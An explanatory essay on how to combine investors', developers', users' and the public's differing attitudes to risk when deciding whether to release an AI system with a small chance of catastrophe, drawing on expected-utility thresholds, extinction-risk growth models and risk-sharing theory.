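# Combining different attitudes to risk before releasing a high-impact AI system

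## The release decision and what the parties disagree about

A developer releases an AI system when it makes the system available outside the group that built it, fully or in stages. Most releases have little effect on people who don't use the product. A few present or future systems could raise living standards for nearly everyone, but could also, with some small probability, cause a single disaster that strikes everyone. Economists have begun to model that combination. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set out scenarios for advanced AI that run from abundance to human extinction, and ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, points out that the AI most able to transform living standards is also the most likely to threaten human survival.

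A planner, however, is one imagined person with one attitude to risk. A real release affects the developers who build the system, the investors who pay for it, the users who work with it, and the wider public, who live alongside it whether or not they want to. These parties cannot each have the release they would have chosen. If the system is released with a 3% chance of catastrophe, a citizen who would have accepted at most one chance in a thousand and an investor who would have accepted one in three both face the same 3%. How to reach one decision from such different attitudes is a problem for social choice theory (the study of how individual preferences can yield a collective choice), welfare economics and the ethics of imposing risk on others.

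### Stakes, beliefs and risk attitudes

People may disagree about a release because they have different things to gain and lose. An investor with a large holding gains more from success than a user who saves an hour a week. Differences in income matter too, even if everyone's income grew at the same rate. Jones weighs the growth that AI brings against the value of a year of life, which he puts at about $250,000 in the United States, or six times annual consumption per person. In the cases he considers most relevant, that multiple rises as people get richer. Somebody on a low income therefore has reason to accept a larger risk of death than a rich person would for the same percentage gain in consumption.

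The parties may also hold different beliefs about how likely the catastrophe is, and small differences can reverse the decision. In one version of Jones's model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a yearly chance of ending humanity. If that chance is 1%, the best policy is to run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated probability of extinction has reached about a third. If the yearly chance is 2%, the best policy is never to start. Jones says he made both rates up, but the lesson does not depend on them. Two people with the same values and the same caution can reach opposite verdicts because one thinks the system is twice as dangerous as the other does. Economists distinguish choices under "risk", where everyone uses the same probabilities, from choices under "uncertainty", where each person has their own. *Social Evaluation under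 Risk and Uncertainty*, by Mongin and Pivato, compares the first to roulette and the second to betting on a horse race.

Parties can disagree about a release even when they have the same stakes and beliefs. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, illustrate this kind of disagreement with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both also think they have about a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant, while the mediocre one is certain to have room. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant and Kate chooses the mediocre one. They differ in risk attitude, which is how much expected benefit each will give up to avoid uncertainty, and neither is mistaken about the food or the odds.

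The distinction matters because each kind of disagreement would be resolved differently. Better testing may bring beliefs together, and dividing the profits differently may change the stakes, but no amount of testing would give Kate the same attitude to risk as Nate. The causes are hard to tell apart from outside, since a person who opposes release may stand to gain little, expect disaster, or simply be cautious. The example below therefore holds stakes and beliefs fixed, so that any remaining disagreement comes from risk attitudes alone.

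### Expected utility and the acceptance threshold

The standard tool for such choices is expected utility. A utility function u gives every outcome a number for how desirable the person finds it. To value a risky option, as Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, puts it informally, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

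In expected utility theory, a person prefers the option with the higher expected utility. *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) uses a definition from economics, on which someone is risk averse about money if she prefers any sum for certain to a gamble with that sum as its average. For instance, she prefers $50 for certain to an even chance of $0 or $100. Expected utility theory accounts for this with a utility function, u, that flattens as money increases. Each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, so losing $50 would lower her utility by more than winning $50 would raise it.

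Economists often use a family of curves with constant relative risk aversion, in which one coefficient, θ, sets the amount of bending. For a living standard c,

u(c) = c^(1−θ) / (1−θ), or u(c) = ln c when θ = 1.

With θ = 0, the curve is a straight line and the person is risk neutral, which means only the average outcome matters to her. The higher θ is, the faster the curve flattens and the more cautious she is. "Relative" means that her attitude to a given proportional gain or loss is the same whether she is rich or poor.

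Now take one release. Everyone has a living standard of 100 if the developer withholds the system, 200 if release succeeds and 10 after a catastrophe. All four parties agree that the probability of catastrophe is p. A person prefers release, or is indifferent, when

(1 − p)u(200) + p·u(10) ≥ u(100).

Solving for p gives the highest probability of catastrophe at which release is still no worse for her than no release. This is her acceptance threshold:

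p∗ = [u(200) − u(100)] / [u(200) − u(10)]

The numerator is the utility she gains if release succeeds, and the denominator is the difference in utility between success and catastrophe. For θ = 2 the utility function reduces to −1/c, so the gain is 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.005, the difference is 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.095, and the threshold is 5.3%. The table gives the threshold for four values of θ. Its last column shows the certain living standard that each party would value as much as a release with a 3% chance of catastrophe. The average living standard after such a release is 194.3.

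| Party | θ | Acceptance threshold | Certain equivalent of release at p = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 0 | 52.6% | 194.3 |
| Developers | 1 | 23.1% | 182.8 |
| Users | 2 | 5.3% | 127.4 |
| The public | 3 | 0.75% | 55.5 |

The risk attitudes assigned to the four parties are invented for illustration, so they are not evidence that investors are risk neutral or that the public is the most cautious. How much risk real people will tolerate is an empirical question, and *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) found only a limited literature on it. Given the same odds and outcomes, the difference in risk attitude alone means that investors in this example would accept a probability of catastrophe 70 times as high as the public would.

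A threshold of this kind is an old device. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains it with three holiday destinations. If somebody prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, the lowest chance of Cardiff, and otherwise Amsterdam, that she would accept in exchange for Bangkok shows how good she thinks Bangkok is. In the release example, the status quo takes the place of Bangkok. If catastrophe has a utility of 0 and success a utility of 1, a person's utility for life without the system is 1 − p∗, which is 0.47 for the investors and more than 0.99 for the public.

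A utility function of this sort has no natural zero or unit. Multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant leaves every preference unchanged. It also leaves the threshold unchanged, because the number or constant cancels out of the fraction. The threshold therefore does not measure strength of feeling. Two people with a threshold of 5.3% may differ completely in how much the outcomes matter to them, since the range may run from torment to bliss for one and from poor to slightly less poor for the other. Their thresholds are comparable as probabilities, but comparing their utilities requires a further assumption, and any rule that adds utilities together will need one.

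Some people will object that they have no threshold, because no benefit could justify any chance of catastrophe. Expected utility theory rules this out through its continuity axiom, under which some small enough chance of the worst outcome is always acceptable for an improvement. Stefánsson points out that many people think they would accept no gamble between losing their life and winning £10, yet they would presumably cross a road to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, despite a tiny chance that a car would kill them. This is a good reply for private risks of that size. It is less obvious that it carries over to a catastrophe that strikes everybody, but the example assumes that it does, and so gives even the public a threshold above zero.

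### How the thresholds depend on the outcomes

Even a very large benefit would not persuade everyone to support release. If success raised the living standard tenfold, to 1,000, the developers' threshold would rise from 23.1% to 50%, but the users' threshold would reach only 9.1% and the public's just under 1%. However large the benefit, the thresholds never go above 10% for users or 1% for the public. This is because utility has a ceiling when θ is greater than 1, and raising the living standard from 100 to 200 already brings utility a good part of the way to that ceiling.

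Jones finds the same pattern in his growth model, where he calls the coefficient γ. With a yearly extinction risk of 1%, raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the total probability of extinction worth accepting from about a third to 4%. Even infinite consumption changes little if utility has a ceiling. Jones makes an exception for AI that lengthens lives, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. Growiec and Prettner similarly find that a planner with realistic risk aversion may prefer to forgo the technology altogether if the risk of extinction cannot be reduced to zero. That conclusion changes only if utility has no ceiling.

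The choice of catastrophe matters just as much. A living standard of 10 is terrible, but people survive it. As the living standard in the catastrophe approaches zero, so does the threshold of anyone with θ of 1 or more, because u then drops without limit. Extinction needs a different treatment, so Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero and adds a constant to the utility of the living, chosen to fit the observed value of a year of life. Applying his formula and value of life to a single doubling of living standards, with extinction as the alternative, gives thresholds of 14.3%, 10.4%, 7.7% and 5.9% for θ = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The order of the parties is unchanged, but the most tolerant now accept only about two and a half times as much risk as the most cautious. Part of the wide gap in the four-party example therefore comes from the disaster it assumes, and the factor of 70 is not a reliable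 guide to other cases.

### Giving extra weight to worse outcomes

An older complaint against the whole approach is that a curved utility function conflates how much a person values having more of something with how they feel about risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but dislikes risking the cup they are sure to get. Expected utility theory gives both the same curve, although only the second is cautious about risk itself.

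People's choices can also conflict with expected utility theory. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function produces both preferences. People seem to put extra weight on removing the last chance of a bad outcome. They could do the same in a release decision, since withholding the system in the example leaves everyone with 100 for certain.

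The main alternative is risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. Under ordinary expected utility, the weight equals the probability. A cautious person uses a smaller weight, such as the probability squared. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a coin flip that wins 200 or loses 100. Its expected value is −100 + 0.5 × 300 = 50, which makes it attractive. With squared probabilities, its value is −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so the cautious person declines.

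If the four parties all squared their probabilities in this way and kept their values of θ, their thresholds would fall to 31.2%, 12.3%, 2.7% and 0.38%. Different combinations of θ and probability weighting can therefore produce the same threshold. A threshold of 5.3% fits a person with θ = 2 who weights outcomes by their plain probabilities and a person with θ of about 1.6 who squares them equally well. This matters when someone wants to infer a party's welfare from its choices, because the two people may agree about how good each life is and disagree only about gambling.

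Risk-weighted theory also has critics. Some defend the principle it gives up, that outcomes common to two options should not affect the choice between them. Others argue that its followers will make plans they later refuse to carry out. Stefánsson and Bradley accept that dislike of risk differs from dislike of outcomes, but they consider it a desire about how chances are distributed, not something separate from a person's desires. The four-party example uses ordinary expected utility, which is easier to calculate with and already produces ample disagreement.

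### From four thresholds to one decision

At a 0.5% probability of catastrophe, all four parties prefer release. At 3% only the public objects, and at 10% the users object too. At 30% only the investors still favour release, and above 52.6% no party does. Between 0.75% and 52.6%, any decision goes against at least one party's preference, so the first question is how to combine the parties' thresholds into one, including whose should count and for how much. Below 0.75%, all four parties agree on release. Many economists would say that this agreement settles the matter, by what Mongin and Pivato call the ex ante Pareto principle, under which society should follow preferences that everyone shares before the outcome is known. The second question is whether such agreement is enough to justify the release.

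## How much risk the parties accept

The thresholds in the four-party example depend on invented values of θ, but combining the attitudes of real parties requires real values. Economists have calculated how large a chance of extinction a planner with a given θ should accept, and experimenters have tried to measure how cautious people are. The calculations take θ as given, and the experiments mostly use small sums of money, so neither gives a party's threshold directly.

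### Jones's cutoff for extinction risk

The first model in Jones's paper is the one described earlier, in which each year of running the AI raises consumption by a proportion g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. The planner should keep the AI running as long as

δ · v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c).

The term u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption, so v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. With the American figure of 6 for v(c) and growth of 10%, a yearly risk of 1% means an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption from another year of use. A risk of 2% doubles that loss to 12%, which is more than the growth, so the planner never starts.

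Once the AI is running, v rises as people get richer. At a yearly risk of 1%, the planner stops the AI when v reaches 10. If θ = 1, v grows only with the logarithm of c, so this takes the 55-fold rise in consumption already mentioned. If θ = 2, v rises linearly with c, and a 57% rise in consumption is enough. If θ = 3, the planner stops the AI after 2.4 years, having taken a total risk of about 2%.

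A release decision is closer to the second model, in which society faces the danger once, at the moment it adopts the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year, unless the AI kills everyone at the outset. The planner adds up the discounted utility of everybody alive at each date, and the highest risk worth taking is

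δ∗ = 1 − W₀ / W₁,

where W₀ is welfare without the AI and W₁ is welfare with it if humanity survives. This is the acceptance threshold p∗ again, with death as the catastrophe and zero as its utility.

The case of θ = 2 shows why the acceptable risk is small. With today's consumption as the unit, Jones uses u(c) = 7 − 1/c, where the 7 makes a year of life worth six years of consumption. Welfare per person is then 325 without the AI and 341.7 with it, so the planner should accept at most a 4.9% chance of extinction. Even infinite consumption from the first day (a "singularity") would raise welfare only to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1%. Most of the welfare comes from being alive at today's standard of living, which extinction would end.

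Jones's cutoffs for four versions of success are as follows.

| θ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If θ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and focuses on higher values of θ.

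Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years, matters far more to a cautious planner than any amount of consumption. In the θ = 2 case, the formula gives a cutoff of 25.8% if the death rate halves and growth stays at its usual 2%, so nearly all of the 29% comes from longer lives. This is because, as Jones puts it, deaths prevented and deaths caused are in the same units. Someone with θ = 3 could therefore accept a one-in-four chance of extinction without being reckless, provided she was confident of the medical benefits, which Jones assumes.

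Lowering the discount rate can raise or lower the cutoff. When Jones lowers the rate net of births from 1% to −0.45%, giving the future more weight, the cutoff for a singularity with θ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. If the AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30.4% to 91.2%, because the extra years that all later generations would live now count for much more. A simpler calculation helps explain the second result. If the same number of people are born every year and each lives twice as long, the population eventually doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would accept a 50% risk of extinction for that doubling.

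These high figures depend on the model treating the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each individual faces the same chance of death in both. Jones accepts that people often think the risk of extinction is worse, and that his cutoffs would be lower if the model reflected that view.

### Growiec and Prettner's planner

Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question about AI that can do every economically valuable job better than a person. In their model such an AI takes over the main economic decisions, and growth rises from 1.75% a year to somewhere between 5% and 40%. If its goals conflict with human flourishing, everyone dies at once. The planner's utility function is

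u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to stay alive, and death again has a utility of zero. The formula for the tolerated risk is the same as Jones's. They use four values of θ, from 0.7 to 2, a range that they say comfortably includes the reasonable estimates from empirical work, and they consider values above 1 the most realistic.

If growth is 30% and the discount rate is 3%, a planner with θ = 0.7 accepts any risk short of certain extinction. With θ = 1 she accepts a 45% risk, with θ = 1.5 a 0.28% risk, and with θ = 2 a 0.00115% risk, or about 1 in 87,000. (The article's text gives 0.0028% for θ = 1.5, but its table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) The tolerated risk falls by a factor of almost 40,000 between θ = 1 and θ = 2, both ordinary values in economics.

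The discount rate matters less, and its effect depends on θ. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient planner accepts a higher risk of immediate extinction, which is true in their table when θ is 1 or less. With θ = 1 and 30% growth, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the tolerated risk from 34% to 88%. With θ = 2, the same change lowers the tolerated risk from 0.0013% to 0.0002%. When utility has a ceiling, ordinary growth eventually brings people close to it anyway, so the AI helps mainly in the early years, but extinction also removes all the later ones.

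A delayed catastrophe is easier to accept. At the same growth and discount rates, a planner with θ = 1.5 would choose the AI even if it were certain to cause extinction, as long as extinction came at least 196 years later. With θ = 1, a delay of 42 years would be enough. In another version of the model, the yearly risk rises with consumption towards a fixed maximum. The planner accepts a maximum of 1.65% with θ = 1 and less than 0.01% with θ = 1.5.

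### Why the two models disagree

For θ = 2, the risk cutoff is 4.9% in Jones and 0.00115% in Growiec and Prettner. Most of this gap comes from the different values the two models use for being alive. Differences in growth and discounting explain very little of it.

Jones chooses the constant in his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, whatever θ is. Growiec and Prettner have no such constant, so the value of life in their model depends on θ and the ratio of today's consumption to subsistence. A starting ratio of about 47,000 reproduces the figures in their table. This number looks like annual consumption in dollars, which would make one dollar a year the point where life stops being worth living. With θ = 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption. At Jones's figure of $40,000 a year for consumption, that is nearly $2 billion, compared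 with the $250,000 he takes from actual valuations.

The table below repeats the calculation with Jones's value of life, keeping Growiec and Prettner's 30% growth and 3% discount rate.

| θ | Years of consumption that a year of life is worth, Growiec and Prettner | Tolerated risk, Growiec and Prettner | Tolerated risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.2 | Any short of certainty | Any short of certainty |
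| 1 | 10.8 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | about 430 | 0.28% | 15.8% |
| 2 | about 47,000 | 0.00115% | 7.8% |

Tolerance still falls steeply as θ rises, but the drop between θ = 1 and θ = 2 is now a factor of eight. The tiny thresholds in the original table therefore reflect an enormous implied value of life more than caution. Anyone using such a model to set a limit for a real release would first have to settle the value of life. Jones's approach has the advantage of using a figure estimated from actual behaviour.

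Neither model shows that any real person has these thresholds. Growiec and Prettner warn that the usual utility function uses a single number, θ, to describe both how people spread their spending over time and how much extinction risk humanity would accept. Nobody knows how closely the two are related, and Growiec and Prettner call the area "uncharted territory".

### Accepting a risk and paying to reduce it

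Jones (2025) shows in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that it would be a mistake to ignore risks below the 4.9% cutoff. This time he assumes that AI development goes ahead and asks how much a purely selfish person, with no concern for future generations, would pay to make it safer.

He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. At that price, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

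The best amount to spend also depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk. In the baseline case, θ is 2, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%, and safety work could remove at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Even with such weak returns, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. When Jones draws the uncertain inputs at random many times, the best level of spending averages above 8% of GDP. Spending nothing is best in some scenarios, mainly those where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

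A person with θ = 2 might accept a 1% risk in return for very fast growth and still want to give up a sixth of national income to reduce that risk. An acceptance threshold compares release only with no release at all, so it leaves out options such as releasing later, once the system is safer. Jones makes the same point about his first paper, where he says it may be best to wait for as long as waiting still reduces the risk.

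### Measuring people's risk attitudes

The models need a value of θ, and the obvious way to get one is to offer people gambles. In a project funded by OpenAI, Clatterbuck and colleagues reviewed methods for doing this for AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. A developer who wants an agent to book flights as its user would has to find out how large a chance of a missed connection that user will accept.

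One common way to measure attitudes to risk is the price list, which Charles Holt and Susan Laury used in a 2002 experiment. Each row offers a choice between a safer gamble, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. Both gambles have a 10% chance of the higher payment in the first row, and this chance rises by 10 percentage points per row until it reaches 100% in the tenth. Everyone should have switched to the riskier gamble by then, and the row where a person switches shows how cautious they are. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that between 56% and 81% of participants were risk averse, depending on the version of the experiment.

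Suppose the four parties from the earlier example filled in this list, considering only the payments. The investors, with θ = 0, would switch at row five and the developers, with θ = 1, at row nine. The users and the public, with θ = 2 and θ = 3, would both switch at row ten, although their thresholds for the release are 5.3% and 0.75%. If members of the public instead thought of the payments as additions to savings of $1,000, they would switch at row five, like the investors, because a few dollars would make almost no difference to them. The same answer can therefore imply quite different values of θ, depending on whether the person considers the payments alone or as additions to savings.

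Larger stakes would help, but most studies can offer them only as imaginary money. Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious when the payments were real. They also became more cautious as real stakes rose, while the size of imaginary stakes made little difference. People seem to underestimate how much they will avoid risk. Any question about a catastrophe has to be hypothetical, so if the same bias applies, the answers will make people look more tolerant of risk than they are.

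The methods also give different results. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a later review by Holt and Laury, which found that even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changes with the method. This is a serious problem for combining attitudes, because anyone using a rule that gives the most cautious party a special role must first identify that party.

Asking people directly works better. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, Thomas Dohmen and others asked how willing people were to take risks, and the answers were a fairly reliable guide to their general tendencies. People's attitudes varied between areas of life, with a correlation of around 0.5 between, say, driving and money, but a single underlying trait explained about 60% of the variation. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore recommend asking users one question, answered on a scale from 0 to 10, and sorting them into five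 broad classes. An agent might plan to reach the airport six hours before an international flight for a user who answers 0 or 1, and one hour before for a user who answers 9 or 10.

That may be good enough for booking flights, especially as the agent can adjust to feedback afterwards. For a release decision, the question could show whether investors as a group are more willing to take risks than the public, but not what probability of catastrophe either group accepts, because there is no known way to convert a 3 out of 10 into a percentage. The question is also about risks people take for themselves, and somebody who enjoys rock climbing may be very unwilling to gamble with other people's lives.

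### What surveys have asked

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate 98 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", rather than asking directly for a percentage. They invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers from outside it.

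The survey defined a risk threshold as a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Its statements covered, among other topics, who should set thresholds, how to justify them and what a company should do after crossing one. The experts broadly agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that conflicts of interest might lead companies to understate risks. They did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold. Possible grounds in the statements included cost-benefit analysis, expert opinion, the limits used in other industries and people's preferences.

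Answers of this kind can help decide who should take part in setting a limit, but they do not include a figure for the limit. A public consultation ran alongside the survey to bring in views the experts might have missed. Schuett and colleagues say they did not intend the survey to capture the full range of opinion among the public or in the AI community, so it would be wrong to read either exercise as a measure of what the public will tolerate.

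A poll that asked people whether they supported a release would come closer, but it would mix up how much risk people tolerate with how much they think there is. A person with a threshold p∗ who thinks the probability of catastrophe is q opposes release when q is greater than p∗, so her "no" shows only that q is the larger number. Suppose one person would accept a 5% risk but thinks the risk is 10%, while another would accept 0.75% and thinks it is 1%. Both answer no. If new tests convinced both of them that the risk was 0.9%, the first would now support release, while the second would still oppose it.

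Asking people only for their probability estimate doesn't reveal how much risk they would accept. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% may find it acceptable or appalling.

The remedy is to state the probability of catastrophe in the question and vary it, much as the price list does. For instance, a pollster could describe the benefits and the catastrophe, say that the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand, and ask whether the system should be released. Other respondents would be told one in a hundred or one in ten. The share in favour at each level would show how thresholds vary. The answers would still not isolate risk attitudes, because some respondents would not believe the stated probability, others would have their own idea of what they stood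 to gain, and some would say no to every version because they object to a company taking the decision for them. But the poll would give a combining rule the input it needs, which is the threshold, whatever mixture of stakes and caution lies behind it.

### Investors and developers

Economists have largely guessed at developers' risk tolerance, and neither of the following claims rests on a measurement. Jones (2025) notes in a set of slides that a planner with θ = 1 would take a 33% risk of extinction, and adds in brackets, "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" Growiec and Prettner suspect the same of political leaders and the heads of AI companies, judging from their public appearances and careers.

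Growiec and Prettner report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have all estimated the probability of an AI disaster at roughly 10% to 25%, and that their companies have kept developing the technology. This suggests that they may accept a risk of that size, but not necessarily because they have a taste for risk. Great hopes for medicine would explain the behaviour equally well. In Jones's model, even a person with θ = 3 would accept a 26.5% risk if success halved the death rate. Competition would also explain it, since a developer who believes that rivals will build the same system anyway may think that withholding its own would barely reduce the danger. The estimates also concern AI as a whole, not any single release.

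For investors, the law itself can produce something that looks like a high tolerance for risk. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they put into a company but do not have to pay for harm beyond that. Take a risk-neutral investor with a stake of $100. A successful release would double it, and a failed one would wipe it out and cause $1,000 of damage to other people. With limited liability she favours release as long as

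(1 − p) · 200 ≥ 100,

which means up to a 50% probability of failure. If she had to pay for the damage as well, the condition would be

(1 − p) · 200 − p · 1,000 ≥ 100,

and her threshold would fall to 8.3%. Her attitude to risk is the same in both cases. The law has changed her stakes, and an observer who saw only her vote at the shareholders' meeting could easily take the result for boldness. Developers have some reasons to be careful that a passive shareholder lacks. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a developer whose AI agents act recklessly may face legal claims and damage to its reputation.

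Spreading money across many companies has a similar effect. Suppose an investor is as cautious as the public in the four-party example (θ = 3). If her whole living standard depends on the release, rising from 100 to 200 after success and falling to 10 after failure, her threshold is 0.75%. If instead she has only 1% of her wealth in the developer and the release affects nothing else she owns, success takes her from 100 to 101 and failure takes her to 99.1. Her threshold is then 51.9%, almost the same as a risk-neutral investor's 52.6%. Founders and employees who hold most of their wealth in one company lack this protection, so on this count they should be more cautious than outside shareholders.

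Both examples describe an ordinary business failure, which leaves the investor alive and the rest of her portfolio intact. In a catastrophe that strikes everyone, her other shares would lose their value too, and limited liability would protect nothing of value. If she understood that, her threshold would return to 0.75%, the same as for anyone who shares her attitude to risk but has no other investments.

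## Why a shared catastrophe cannot be spread or compensated

An investor who puts 1% of her wealth into a developer limits her risk by holding a small share and leaving the rest to others. Groups whose members differ in risk attitude also divide risk, with the bolder members taking more of it and the cautious ones giving up some of the gain in return. Nobody has to change their attitude, and the group can often accept ventures that every member would refuse alone. If the parties to a release could trade risk this way, they would have much less need for a rule to combine their thresholds.

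### How groups trade risk

Couples trade risk without thinking of it that way. *Intra household Risk Sharing* (2026) models two-earner couples who invest together over their lives, with the less risk-averse partner partly insuring the other's consumption against bad outcomes. Chiappori, Samphantharak and colleagues (2014), in *Heterogeneity and Risk Sharing in Village Economies*, estimated risk aversion among households in Thai villages from records of their consumption. Risk aversion varied substantially between households, and the data were consistent with full insurance within each village. When a risk affects a whole village, the less cautious households in theory absorb more of it in return for a payment. Removing those risks would help the average household, but the households that earn this payment would be worse off by several percent of their consumption.

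Robert Wilson gave the general theory in *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968). A syndicate is a group that makes a joint decision under uncertainty and divides the result. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, trace the subject to Kenneth Arrow's work on markets under uncertainty and Karl Borch's on efficient risk sharing. Pratt and Zeckhauser study a version in which the status quo stands unless all members agree on which risk to take and how to divide the payoff. They assume at first that all members use the same probabilities, so no two members can both expect to gain by betting against each other.

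Wilson's best-known result is for exponential utility,

u(x) = −exp(−x/τ),

where τ is the person's risk tolerance, measured in money. A higher τ means a bolder person. If the payoff follows a normal distribution, the certain sum that she values as much as the gamble is

CE = mean − variance / (2τ).

*Ralph's heterogeneous partnership* (2017), a teaching exercise, applies this formula to two partners with tolerances of 125 and 500.

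Suppose three people have risk tolerances of 10, 20 and 30, with money measured in thousands of dollars, and are offered a venture with a mean payoff of 4 and a variance of 300. The whole venture is worth −11 to the first person, −3.5 to the second and −1 to the third, so none of them would take it alone. But someone who takes a share s gets s times the mean and s² times the variance, so splitting the venture reduces each person's cost of risk faster than it reduces their expected gain. The total cost of the risk is lowest when the shares are proportional to the tolerances, which here means a sixth, a third and a half. These shares are worth 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 to their holders, so all three accept.

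Those values add up to 1.5, which equals 4 − 300 / (2 × 60). The group chooses like one person with a risk tolerance of 60, the sum of 10, 20 and 30, so it accepts more risk than any member would alone. If someone thinks the division is unfair, fixed payments between members can change who gets the 1.5 without changing which ventures the group should accept.

Sharing risk makes some groups bolder, but not all. Chambers and Echenique (2012), in *When does aggregation reduce risk aversion?*, characterise the rules under which a household that shares risk is less risk averse than each of its members. They require the rule to respect unanimous preferences and to satisfy an invariance condition. Of the rules that qualify, only the sum of certainty equivalents (the quantity maximised in the example) never ranks a compromise between two riskless divisions below both of them. *When does aggregation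 reduce uncertainty aversion?* (2009) gives a parallel result for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. By contrast, *Individual vs. Aggregate Preferences* describes an economy of only risk seekers that is risk averse in aggregate.

In 1970, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind applied the idea of sharing risk to governments. If a government spreads a project's gains and losses over enough taxpayers, each share becomes so small that the total cost of the risk approaches zero, and the government should judge the project by its average return alone. The risk of the venture above would cost one person with a tolerance of 20 the equivalent of $7,500. Spread evenly over a million such people, it would cost less than one cent in total. Arrow and Lind assumed that the project's returns were unrelated to the rest of national income. If the returns rose and fell with national income, taxpayers would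 bear their small losses when the rest of the economy was also doing badly.

### When everyone bears the whole loss

These results all depend on people being able to divide the loss. Three people who share a loss of $30,000 can each lose $10,000. But if a disaster kills three people, each loses a whole life, and adding a fourth person to the group makes nobody's loss smaller.

Suppose that each of the three people in the same example must take the entire venture, because whatever happens to one happens to all. The venture is then worth −11, −3.5 and −1 to them, as before, or −15.5 in total. Because the total is negative, payments between them cannot make all three values positive, so somebody must object. The group's tolerance per person is now 16.4, the harmonic mean of 10, 20 and 30, which is closer to the most cautious member's tolerance than to the boldest member's. It would be no higher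 with a million people. Eliashberg and Winkler (1981), in *Risk Sharing and Group Decision Making*, describe the outcome of a group decision as a list of what each member receives. A group can choose among many such lists when a loss is divisible, but extinction allows only one, in which everyone dies.

Some trade remains possible if a catastrophe leaves survivors with something to share. In the four-party example, the public rejects a release with a 3% chance of catastrophe. No payment after a success would change that, because the public's threshold stays below 1% however large the gain. But the public would accept the 3% risk if a payment after the catastrophe raised its living standard from 10 to 19.9. The investors are risk neutral, so they would willingly promise this payment, although keeping the promise would leave them with almost nothing. This works only if there are as many investors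 as members of the public. If the public outnumbers them a hundred to one, everything the investors have left would add only 0.1 to each person's living standard.

Insurance has the same difficulty. Suppose that 1,000 people each face a 1% yearly risk of losing $100,000, and each pays a yearly premium of $1,000 into a fund, which collects $1 million a year. If the risks are independent, the fund pays about ten claims a year, and with reserves for 20 claims it would fall short less than once in 500 years. If one event causes all the losses, the fund has no claims in most years and then $100 million in claims at once. In that year it can only return each member's $1,000 premium.

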